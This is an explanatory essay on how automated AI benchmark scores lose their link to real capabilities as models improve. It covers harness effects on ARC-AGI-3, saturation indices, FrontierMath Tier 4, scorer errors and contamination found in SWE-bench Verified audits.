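# Why automated evaluation metrics drift away from the capabilities they measure as AI models improve

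## How a capability is turned into a score

An automated evaluation metric is a rule that turns an AI model's outputs into a score without a person judging each one. Developers publish scores when they release a model, researchers use them to choose between methods, and customers and governments use them to judge what a system can do. The people who build a metric can check it only on the systems that exist at the time. If later systems are far better, the score may no longer reflect the ability it once measured, even if the test hasn't changed.

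A *capability* here means what a model can do across a stated range of tasks. People infer it from performance rather than observing it directly. They usually do this with a *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks together with a metric and the conditions under which models attempt the tasks. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that users care more about whether a system can do mathematics than about how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark, because its mathematical ability determines whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

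### The parts of the process

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) borrows a scheme from Wallach and colleagues for the steps needed to turn a word like "reasoning" into a score. The word's meaning can change at every step. The scheme starts with the *background concept*, which covers everything the word means to different people and for different purposes. The test builder narrows this to one explicit definition, the *systematised concept*, then builds a *measurement instrument* for that definition and uses it to produce *measurements*.

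GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of grade-school word problems, is a simple example of how a capability is turned into a score. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, divide it into a phenomenon (multi-step mathematical reasoning), a task (short free answers to the word problems) and a metric (exact match with the answer key). They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school maths, but are more doubtful when people extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

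A benchmark's tasks or questions, called its *items*, are always a sample. Nobody can write every possible word problem, so a benchmark might use a few thousand, and it matters how its builder chose them. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics contest that forbids calculators. Its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on AIME problems would not predict its performance on the same problems with larger numbers. Convenience can also skew the sample. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) gives the example of a benchmark for "agentic tool use", meaning how well a model operates other software. The benchmark might cover the full range of tool use, or only the part that is easy to score automatically, such as whether each call to an outside program succeeded.

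The score also depends on the conditions of the attempt, which include the wording of the prompt, the tools available, the limits on time or length, and the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the task. The model in the original GSM8K paper had a calculator, so a model tested on GSM8K without one is taking a somewhat different test.

The *scorer*, which marks each output, may be an answer key, a program that runs the model's code against tests, or a second language model acting as judge. If an answer key covers only final answers, a lucky guess gets the same mark as an answer reached by proof.

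The last step is to put the marks on a scale. Usually the score is a plain average, S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/n, where each s is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Some scales are more elaborate. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, divides a human baseline number of actions for each level by the number the model needs, then squares the result. A model that needs ten times as many actions as the baseline earns 1% for the level, instead of the 10% it would earn without squaring. Later levels also count for more than early ones. These choices are defensible, but they mean that equal steps on the scale are not necessarily equal steps in ability.

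### Conditions belong to the measurement

ARC-AGI-3 is also the clearest recent example of how much test conditions can affect a score. Its games come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same set of games, which the foundation keeps off the public internet. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the difference came from what the model could retain from one move to the next.

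The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Between moves, the model keeps only the visible notes it has written. The Provider Adapter harness uses features designed by the model's developer. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and applies *compaction*, which replaces the history of a long conversation with a condensed version. The two headline figures also come from different settings for how much reasoning the model does, so the full set of results makes a fairer comparison.

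| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At the same maximum effort, the harness alone accounts for about 36 points. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* highlights the bottom row, where Astra in the adapter, with reasoning effort set to none, still beats its best Standard result by 34 points.

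OpenAI had already described the likely mechanism for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness of the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model had to work out the game afresh at each move. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model used about a sixth as many output tokens (the word fragments that a model writes). OpenAI ran that test itself and has an interest in the higher number, but the foundation's own results for Astra point the same way, which makes the explanation easier to believe.

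ARC Prize treats the two harnesses as measures of different things. One shows how models compare under a shared interface, and the other shows how well a model performs with the equipment its developer built for it. The foundation also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to handle the games under the Standard conditions. The Decoder reports that ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but finds this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

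Comparisons can mislead when people drop the label. Press reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had also published the comparison, later pointed out that the first score came from the adapter and the second from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness alone, the score rises from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement but smaller than the press comparison suggested.

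### Reliability and validity

*Reliability* is how closely a score would match if someone repeated the measurement. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a second run can give a different score. ARC Prize states in its testing policy that it uses a single run rather than an average of several, which keeps costs down but makes some results hard to interpret. In the Standard column above, Astra does worse at low reasoning effort (17.5%) than with none (35.2%). With one run per setting, we can't tell whether a little reasoning really hurts in these games or whether a repeat would reverse the order.

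The choice of items also adds noise to the score. If a model has a true success rate p and the benchmark has n independent items, the standard error of the score is √(p(1−p)/n). For a model with a true success rate of 80%, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 items and about 1.3 with 1,000. A two-point lead on a 100-item test is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another, unless an item-by-item comparison shows a more consistent advantage.

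*Validity* is how far the evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the intended capability. The concept comes from psychology. *The Benchmark Trap* cites the definition by Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in which the problem of validity arises whenever people interpret a test as a measure of a quality they cannot measure directly.

A score can be reliable without being valid. The written theory test for a driving licence is reliable because a candidate who sits two versions a week apart will get nearly the same mark. It is probably also a valid measure of whether the candidate knows the road rules, but it is a poor measure of whether they can steer a car through traffic, and repeating the test will not make it a better one.

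The test is the same in both readings, which suggests that validity belongs to the use of a score, not to the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) takes this view from the educational theorist Michael Kane and expresses it as M(F) ∧ A → I, where M(F) is the measurements on a set of models F, A is a set of further assumptions, and I is the conclusion drawn. To infer that a model would do about as well on new items of the same kind, it is enough that the evaluation items are independent of the model (nobody trained it on them), drawn independently from one population, and numerous. A conclusion about mathematical ability in general needs more, including some reason to think that the items represent that ability.

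Most of the trouble with improving models arises because assumptions that hold for one set of models, F, can fail for another. Suppose examiners find that learners who get high marks on the driving theory test also tend to drive well. That is plausible, since the learners who have revised most have often had the most lessons too. Among experienced drivers the link could vanish, even though the evidence from learners was sound, because they can all drive and their marks now depend on who has read the rule book recently. Similarly, evidence that a benchmark tracks ability well among models that answer 40% of its items correctly does not show that it does so among models that answer 90% correctly. The independence condition can also fail over time. It holds for every model that developers trained before the benchmark appeared, but may not hold for models they trained on web pages that quote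 it.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. If "reasoning" and "knowledge" are separate capabilities, two reasoning benchmarks should agree with each other more than a reasoning benchmark agrees with a knowledge benchmark. Often they did not. Among capability benchmarks, rankings agreed about as strongly across labels as within them. In some cases, benchmarks that shared a design feature, such as the answer format, agreed more closely than benchmarks that shared a concept. One possible reason for the overlap between labels, according to Kearns, is that model size predicts performance so strongly that statistical methods for extracting capabilities from scores tend to recover size instead. The study also grouped the benchmarks under fairly broad labels of its own, which may account for some of the overlap. Still,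 a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark seems to be weaker evidence about reasoning in particular than the benchmark's name suggests.

### What benchmark builders report

Bean and colleagues studied how often benchmark creators address these issues. They started with 46,114 articles from six leading machine learning and language processing conferences, up to 2024, and narrowed them to 2,189 with a keyword search. GPT-4o mini then removed the clearly irrelevant ones, leaving 522. Twenty-nine experts read those, kept the 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about what each benchmark was meant to measure, which tasks and scorer it used, and what its creators claimed.

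Only 16.0% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Given the size of the errors calculated above, many published differences between models may be noise, and readers of the other 84% of articles have little way to tell which.

Of the articles, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, but the experts classed 47.8% of those definitions as contested, with "harmlessness" a typical example. Only about two articles in five therefore gave a widely agreed definition. In 61.2% of cases the phenomenon was a composite of several abilities, which makes a single average hard to interpret because two models can reach the same average through different strengths. Most articles (81.3%) used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Just over half (53.4%) presented evidence that the benchmark measures what its builders intended.

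These figures describe what the papers report, and a benchmark can be sound even if its paper has no error bars. Most articles had one main reviewer. On the 46 that two people reviewed, agreement averaged 0.524 on a chance-corrected measure where 1 is perfect, so the percentages are approximate. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. I doubt that any of this explains the low 16% figure, since whether an article contains a statistical test is about the easiest item on the list to check.

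### Three ways for a score to part from a capability

When models improve, a score can fail in ways that look alike on a chart and call for different repairs.

One is *loss of resolution*, where real differences between models no longer show in their scores. On MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, the best methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy, as Freiesleben and Zezulka note. That figure is strong evidence that they can read digits, but it is little help in ranking them. This state is usually called saturation. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) stress in *EvalSafetyGap* that it has no universal threshold, because it depends on which models people want to compare and under what protocol. The Astra results contain a likely case. Under the Standard harness, the scores for different reasoning efforts span 45 points, but under the adapter they span barely three. Effort may have stopped mattering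 under the adapter, or the scores may have had no room left to rise. The same problem occurs at the bottom of a scale. GPT-5.5 scored 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3, so a slightly weaker model could hardly have scored any differently.

*Bias that grows with capability* is a systematic error that gets larger as models get better. Suppose that 5 items in a 100-item benchmark have a wrong answer in the key. A model that can solve 40% of the items, spread evenly, scores 38 and loses two points to the faulty key. A model that can solve all of them scores 95 and loses five. Using harder items or more runs would not fix this, since the error repeats every time. Because the bias grows, it makes progress look slower than it is, whereas a bias that was the same for every model would do little harm to comparisons. A scorer that gives credit to skilful but wrong work would make progress look faster than it is.

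The remaining failure is a *change of meaning*, where the same score comes to reflect something else. Psychologists know it from intelligence tests. As Fodor (2025), in *Line Goes Up?*, recounts, people who practise or receive coaching on parts of an IQ test get higher scores, but the test then becomes less predictive of how they do on other tasks. A score of 120 after coaching is the same number as a score of 120 without it, and weaker evidence of the same ability. Fodor, a sceptic about language models, expects the effect to be worse for them, since developers can fit a model to a test far more thoroughly than a tutor can fit a pupil. (Goodhart's law is the general form of the worry: a stand-in measure tends to stop tracking its target once people optimise for it.)

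A score can also be misleading even when the model wasn't trained to do well on the test. BBQ is a set of questions meant to reveal social bias in a model's answers. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy ranks models more like reasoning benchmarks do than like other bias benchmarks do, so a model may score higher because it reasons better. Recent commercial model releases often report no other bias benchmark. The study compares models from a single period, so it cannot show whether BBQ accuracy tracked bias better among earlier, weaker models.

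## Scores that bunch at the top of the scale

Most benchmark scores have a maximum. As the best models approach it, their scores differ by only a few items, and the benchmark no longer ranks them clearly. This would happen even with a perfect answer key and secret questions, because models that answer nearly every item correctly must have nearly equal averages.

### The arithmetic of the ceiling

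Suppose one model answers 98% of questions correctly and another answers 99%. The second makes half as many mistakes, which would matter to a hospital choosing between them. But on a 100-question test, their scores would differ by only one question on average, and chance could easily reverse their ranking.

To work out how much is lost, we need a link between ability and score. A common choice is the logistic curve, the simplest in item response theory, P = 1/(1 + e^−(θ−b)), where P is the chance of answering an item correctly, θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both on the same scale. When ability equals difficulty, P is 0.5. As ability rises further, P approaches 1 and the curve's slope, P(1−P), approaches 0, so near the top a lot of extra ability adds very little to the expected score.

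For n items of equal difficulty, the standard error from the previous section, √(P(1−P)/n), also shrinks near the top, but more slowly than the slope does. Dividing the slope by the standard error gives the signal per unit of ability, √n × √(P(1−P)). For a single item, this is 0.50 when P is 0.5, 0.22 when P is 0.95 and 0.10 when P is 0.99. Because the signal grows with the square root of n, a benchmark where P is 0.99 needs about 25 times as many items to match the signal of one where P is 0.5.

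| Chance of success | Signal per unit of ability, one item | Items needed to match 100 items at 50% | Percentage points gained from one more unit of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 100 | 23.1 |
| 90% | 0.30 | 278 | 6.1 |
| 95% | 0.22 | 526 | 3.1 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 2,525 | 0.6 |

Equal gains in percentage points are therefore not equal gains in ability. On this scale, a model needs 0.20 more units of ability to go from 50% to 55%, 0.75 to go from 90% to 95%, and 1.84 to go from 94% to 99%. Even if ability rose at a steady rate, a chart of scores would flatten near the top, and a reader could mistake this for a slowdown in progress.

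The exact figures depend on the logistic curve, which is a convention, but any score with a maximum has to flatten somewhere.

Real benchmarks also mix easy and hard items, which keeps them useful for longer. Suppose half of a 100-item benchmark is three units harder than the other half. A model whose ability matches the hard half answers about 95% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones correctly, for a score of about 73%. The benchmark measures that model about as precisely as 330 easy items would.

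### An index of saturation

Saturation has no universal threshold, but researchers can still try to measure its degree. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. The definition excludes human performance because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another.

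Their index starts with the five best scores on a benchmark's leaderboard, s₁ to s₅. They estimate the standard error of each score with the usual formula, except that they replace the number of items n with an "effective" number, n^α. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1, and they set it at 0.5. They then divide the gap between the first and fifth scores by the standard error of that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( s₁(1−s₁)/n^α + s₅(1−s₅)/n^α )

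The saturation index is exp(−R²). It is close to 1 when the scores are bunched within the estimated error and close to 0 when they are far apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7, moderate from 0.3, low from 0.01 and very low below that.

Setting α = 1 gives the textbook error formula. Akhtar and colleagues chose a lower value because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and under the textbook formula the very large ones would nearly always look unsaturated. At α = 0.5, a benchmark with 500 items is treated as if it had 22, and one with 10,000 items as if it had 100. The value 0.5 is a practical compromise and isn't derived from statistical theory.

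Depending on the choice of α, the same five scores can put a benchmark in any of three categories. Suppose a benchmark has 500 items, and the best model scores 93% and the fifth-best 90%. At α = 0, where the number of items has no effect, the index is 0.99. At α = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 8.3 points, R is 0.36 and the index is 0.88, which is high. At α = 1, the standard error is 1.8 points, R is 1.70 and the index is about 0.055, which is low.

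Akhtar and colleagues found the same problem across their sample in a sensitivity analysis. When they changed α from 0.5 to 1, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, and when they changed it to 0, 23.3% did. Using the top three models instead of the top five left 48.3% in the same category. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations between 0.88 and 0.92 (1 would mean an identical order). The index is therefore more useful for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

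Neither setting of α fits the category names well. With 500 items and α = 0.5, a benchmark can count as highly saturated even if its first and fifth models are 2.8 ordinary standard errors apart, which most researchers would accept as a real difference. With α = 1, five equally good models with independent errors would typically differ enough by chance to give an R of about 1.6 and an index of about 0.07, so the benchmark would count as having *low* saturation.

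The formula also treats each score as if it came from a separate test, although all the models attempt the same items. In the example, the best model solves 465 of the 500 items and the fifth-best solves 450. If the best model solves everything the other does, plus 15 more, that is strong evidence of a difference, because if the two were really equal, the chance that all 15 disagreements would fall on the same side is about 1 in 16,000. If each model instead solves dozens of items that the other misses, a net lead of 15 could easily be luck. The leaderboard scores are the same in both cases, so researchers need item-by-item results to tell which is true, and leaderboards often leave those out.

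### Sixty benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues applied their index to 60 text-only benchmarks. They found candidates in highly cited papers and in 61 reports that major AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Together, those reports used 190 benchmarks. A benchmark from the reports had to appear in at least five of them, and every benchmark needed clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. The team then added some benchmarks to fill gaps, such as multilingual ones. Twenty-three researchers recorded the properties of each benchmark, including its age, size and answer format, and who wrote the questions.

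Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. These counts use α = 0.5 and could be quite different with another value of α.

In a regression that included all the properties, a benchmark's age and its number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The finding about size is partly built into the index, because the number of items is one of its inputs. If the benchmark in the example had 10,000 items and the same scores, its index would fall from 0.88 to 0.56. More items do improve resolution, as the ceiling arithmetic shows, but the regression is weak independent evidence of this.

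The finding about age is more informative because age is not an input to the index, but it is also less certain. Among benchmarks up to two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. This raw trend was not statistically significant, and age had a more consistent effect only in the regression. The selection rules may have hidden part of the trend because they excluded benchmarks without current leaderboards, and people tend to stop updating an old benchmark's leaderboard once every good model aces it.

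Even if the effect of age is real, its cause is unclear. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that developers repeatedly optimise their models against the same fixed test, although they acknowledge that their data can't establish this. A simpler explanation is that people built the older benchmarks to challenge weaker models, and the models have since improved.

Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions the owner keeps secret. This is the study's best-known claim. In slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) list the idea that private test sets protect against saturation among the myths that the study disproves.

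That is too strong. The study failed to detect a benefit from secrecy, but it had little chance of detecting one, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of the four had been saturated, the result would not have passed the usual 5% test on a simple count. With 29 of 60 benchmarks saturated, a random group of four would contain no saturated ones about 6% of the time. There is also no reason to expect secrecy to stop saturation altogether, because a model can get better at a task even when the questions are kept out of its training data.

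The comparison of answer formats is more reliable because the two groups were of similar age. The study's 28 benchmarks with closed formats, such as multiple choice, and its 31 with open-ended answers did not differ noticeably in saturation. Multilingual benchmarks seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average, which probably explains most of the difference. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of comparable age. This is the most encouraging result for benchmark builders, although the age differences between the groups make it hard to be sure that the experts were responsible.

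### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

Top models' scores can also bunch together far below the maximum, which Akhtar and colleagues call *stagnation*. This might happen because the models share a weakness that a new training method could fix, because the scores are too noisy, or because something in the benchmark prevents higher scores. Akhtar and Reuel give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example. Models' scores on its puzzles stayed close for some time, then spread out after developers improved how they built the models.

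The index cannot distinguish stagnation from saturation, because it depends on the gap between scores and not on how close they are to the maximum. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as an estimate of the ceiling. On a 500-item benchmark, the index is 0.96 when the top model scores 43% and the fifth scores 40%, but only 0.88 when they score 93% and 90%. This difference makes sense for a measure of resolution, since three points in the middle of the scale represent a smaller difference in ability than three points near the top. But it means that some of the 29 benchmarks may have plenty of room left above the best score.

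*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) used the same index to compare kinds of task. The highly saturated maths benchmarks all had near-perfect top scores. Most writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, and all but one of those were highly saturated. Some question-answering benchmarks with ambiguous questions, such as Natural Questions, also plateaued well short of a perfect score.

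Majumdar argues that these tasks have lower ceilings because the prompt doesn't contain everything that determines the desired output. He defines a task's reliability ceiling as I(X;Y)/H(Y), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the desired output Y and I(X;Y) is how much of it the prompt X removes. Supplying missing information, such as a relevant document, raises the ceiling, but part of the gap between the ceiling and 1 is permanent if quality depends on the reader's taste, as it may for a poem.

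The formula gives an upper limit on how much a model's output can reveal about the desired output. It does not directly predict a benchmark score, and the plateaus could have other causes, such as a scorer that fails to give credit for good work. Still, Majumdar's comparison is a reason not to assume that the highest achievable score is 100%. Models stuck at 70% might improve with a better training method, or they might already have reached the highest score achievable on that benchmark.

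In other cases the scorer discards differences in the outputs. In *SEAL*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took eight closely matched models on each of four benchmarks, including GSM8K, the grade-school word problems from the previous section. They had a language model compare every pair using the models' existing outputs. The resulting rankings often differed from the original ones. On GSM8K the two rankings were negatively correlated (−0.57), and the top-ranked model was different on all four benchmarks.

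Chen and colleagues conclude that a saturated benchmark can become informative again if researchers change how they score it. That is probably true, but the new scores may measure something else. When two models both solve a word problem, the judge can compare only qualities such as the clarity of their working. That comparison could help a school choose a tutor, but it would not settle which model is better at arithmetic. A negative correlation between the judge's scores and accuracy suggests that the judge was rewarding something other than arithmetic skill.

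Akhtar and colleagues point out that when scores bunch at the top of a valid benchmark, models may have mastered the task. This is probably the case for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits.

Saturation also has little effect on what a benchmark can show about a single model. If a model gets 990 of 1,000 representative problems right, its failure rate on similar problems is probably between about 0.5% and 2%. That estimate is useful even if five other models have the same score. An old benchmark can still reveal a fault in a new model, since a drop to 60% would be obvious.

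But concluding that a model has mastered a skill requires evidence that the test problems are representative and that the remaining errors are not all of one kind. A model that fails 1% of problems at random is safer to rely on than one that fails every problem involving dates, even if those make up only 1% of the test.

### FrontierMath Tier 4

Scores can quickly reach the ceiling of a benchmark that was extremely hard when it appeared. FrontierMath is a set of original problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, written and checked by expert mathematicians, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. A model can reason at length and run Python code before it submits an answer, and each answer earns either one point or none.

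FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025 with 50 problems, 48 of which Epoch kept private for scoring. The best score on launch day was 6.25%, or three problems, according to the Manifold prediction market question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch's page gives 2% for Grok 4 that month, although technical errors affected 8 of the 48 attempts.

Scores then climbed. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and Gemini 3 Pro later reached 19%. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 98% for Astra and described the benchmark as saturated. Vellum, a software company that reproduced OpenAI's results, gives the score as 97.6%.

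| Model | Score | Problems solved | Version of Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (high) | 6.25% | 3 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5 Pro | 13% | 6 of 48 | Original |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 9 of 48 | Original |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | 18 of 48 | Original |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 of 41 | Corrected |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 36 of 41 | Corrected |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 of 41 | Corrected |

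The first and last rows are 14 months apart, and the test changed in between. In November 2025, Epoch gave models ten times as many tokens. In June 2026, after finding errors, it released a new version that corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 2026). Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog, reports that scores rose across the board while the rankings stayed broadly the same.

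The corrections probably can't explain the whole rise. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18 of the original problems. If all 18 remained in the new version and it had also solved all 12 corrected problems, it would have scored 30 out of 41, or 73%. Even under these generous assumptions, it would have solved ten fewer problems than Astra.

There is also little sign that leaked answers drove the earlier part of the rise. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 private problems and their solutions, while Epoch withholds the other 20. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the withheld ones. If its training had included the solutions, we would expect the opposite pattern. The difference was not statistically significant and isn't evidence about Astra, but it suggests that scores on this largely private benchmark rose toward the maximum mainly because models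 got better at the mathematics.

With only 41 scored problems, FrontierMath Tier 4 is now very coarse at the top of its scale. The *FrontierMath Tier 4* page on LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark results, lists a 100% score for GPT-6.1 Sol in an Epoch evaluation from late September 2026, one problem more than Astra's 40 out of 41. A 95% confidence interval for Astra's score runs from about 87% to 99.6%, so its true failure rate on such problems could be as high as one in eight or as low as one in 250.

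Harder questions can keep scores from bunching at the top of the scale, but they may make scores bunch at the bottom instead. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still unsolved in August 2026. A model has to write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step, and it gets one attempt per problem with a budget of $300. A pre-release version of Astra solved two of the 68, or 3%. The other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

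Astra leads Fable 5.1 by 40 to 36 on one benchmark and by 2 to 0 on the other. Neither lead is convincing on its own, because scores are close to the ceiling on the first benchmark and close to the floor on the second. The low scores also partly reflect the work of translating proofs into Lean, which turned one 18-page proof of an Erdős problem into 1.2 million lines of code.

The Erdős scores also depend on luck and money. In further attempts with larger budgets and different settings, Astra solved three more problems at least once, but each took several tries. The extra work brought the total cost to more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the original run.

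In a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, Greg Burnham argued in May 2026 that the classic reasoning benchmark was finished. He wrote that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of four conveniences: text-only questions, short tasks, easy grading, and human experts who are better than the models. FrontierMath Erdős still has text-only questions and automatic grading, but its tasks can take many hours, and no human expert had solved them when Epoch chose them.

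## Correct work marked wrong and poor work marked right

Benchmarks often mark some answers incorrectly, which is a separate problem from scores bunching at the top of the scale. Auditors of three well-known benchmarks have found faults in a large share of the items they checked, and experienced programmers have rejected much of the code that passed a benchmark's tests.

Answer keys and test programs are the simplest scorers. Someone writes both before the model answers, so either can reject a good answer that the writer didn't foresee or accept a bad one that happens to fit.

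### What the mistakes do to a score

Let a be a model's true success rate, β the share of its correct work that the scorer rejects, and α the share of its inadequate work that the scorer accepts. Correct work is a share a of all answers, and 1 − β of it passes. Inadequate work is the remaining 1 − a, and α of it passes. So:

observed score = a(1 − β) + (1 − a)α

Suppose β is 5% and α is 2%.

| True success rate | Observed score | Points lost | Share of lost points due to the scorer |
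|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20.6% | 79.4 | 1% |
| 60% | 57.8% | 42.2 | 7% |
| 90% | 85.7% | 14.3 | 31% |
| 98% | 93.1% | 6.9 | 71% |

When a model's true success rate is 60%, the scorer wrongly rejects 3 points of correct work, a small part of the 42 points lost. At 98%, wrong rejections account for 4.9 of the 6.9 points lost. This is the growing bias described earlier, and it makes up a larger share of the failures because the model also makes fewer real mistakes. Researchers who read a model's failures to find out what it can't do will learn a lot at 60%, but at 98% nearly three in four of the failures they read will be correct answers.

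The formula can also be written as α + a(1 − α − β), which is linear in a. With these error rates, a real gain of ten points raises the expected score by 9.3 points. A better model still gets a higher expected score as long as α and β are the same for every model and add up to less than 1. The ranking can be wrong when the error rates differ between models.

One reason for a difference is exposure, which means that a model saw a benchmark's questions or answers in training or looks them up during the test. On a 100-question test with five wrong answers in the key, a model that solves every question by its own work should score 1 − β, or 95%. A model that scores 97% must have given at least two of the key's wrong answers. If the answers are large numbers, it is unlikely to have matched them by luck. The model might have made the same mistakes as the person who wrote the questions, or the auditor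 might have miscounted the errors in the key. But the model might also have seen the key, in which case it gained marks for repeating mistakes, while a better model that worked out the right answers lost marks.

### Working code that fails the tests

SWE-bench is a benchmark of software repair, built in 2023 from 12 open-source Python projects. Each item gives the model an issue, which is a written report of a bug or missing feature, and the code as it stood at the time. The model writes a *patch*, a set of edits to the code. The scorer then runs tests that failed before a human programmer resolved the issue and passed afterwards, plus others that should pass both before and after. The patch must pass all of these tests, and the model never sees them.

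Programmers wrote each SWE-bench test to check one particular fix, and the test may depend on details that the issue never mentions. OpenAI knew about this problem in 2024, when it had three software engineers review each of 1,699 items and kept 500 to form SWE-bench Verified. In the six months to early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the benchmark.

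OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in at least 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of the original fix that a correct solution didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description left out. The other seven had assorted faults.

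One problem requires making a diagram tool read Python's type hints. Its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description never mentions that name, so a working solution that uses another name fails. Another problem comes from a fix for three separate bugs in mathematical software. Its tests cover all three bugs, but its description covers only one.

The 59.4% is the faulty share of the 138 problems OpenAI audited, not of all 500 in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI chose those problems because o3, a strong model, often failed them, and faulty tests are much more common among such problems. If the same rate held for all 500, about 297 would be faulty, which is hard to reconcile with scores of around 80%. If the 362 problems outside the audit are all sound, the faulty share is 82 out of 500, or 16.4%. The true share could be somewhat higher, since o3 may have solved some faulty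 problems consistently because it had seen them in training.

The audit would also miss false acceptance in problems whose tests accept almost any solution, because o3 would have passed them every time and they would not have been selected.

If the 82 faulty problems rejected every correct solution, the ceiling would be 83.6%. The best score was still below that, so it gave no sign of exposure. The evidence came from individual tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 that OpenAI had judged almost impossible, worth 6.2 percentage points, or about as much as the six-month gain in the best score. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only` that the problem statement doesn't explicitly specify. In its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its final answer, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the web software involved, had added the parameter in about version 4.1.

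OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. This is good evidence of exposure, but OpenAI doesn't report how often it happened.

With these numbers, a better model can rank below a worse one. Suppose a model that has seen the benchmark solves 374 of the 418 sound problems and 31 of the faulty ones, for a score of 81%. A second model that has not seen the benchmark solves 395 of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones, for a score of 79%. On the sound problems alone, the second model leads by 94% to 89%.

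OpenAI had a competitive reason to criticize SWE-bench Verified, because Anthropic's models had held the top score for most of the benchmark's history. But OpenAI had built the benchmark itself, and anyone can check OpenAI's examples against the public items.

### The replacement had the same fault

After the audit, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer and more realistic tasks, but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. The best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

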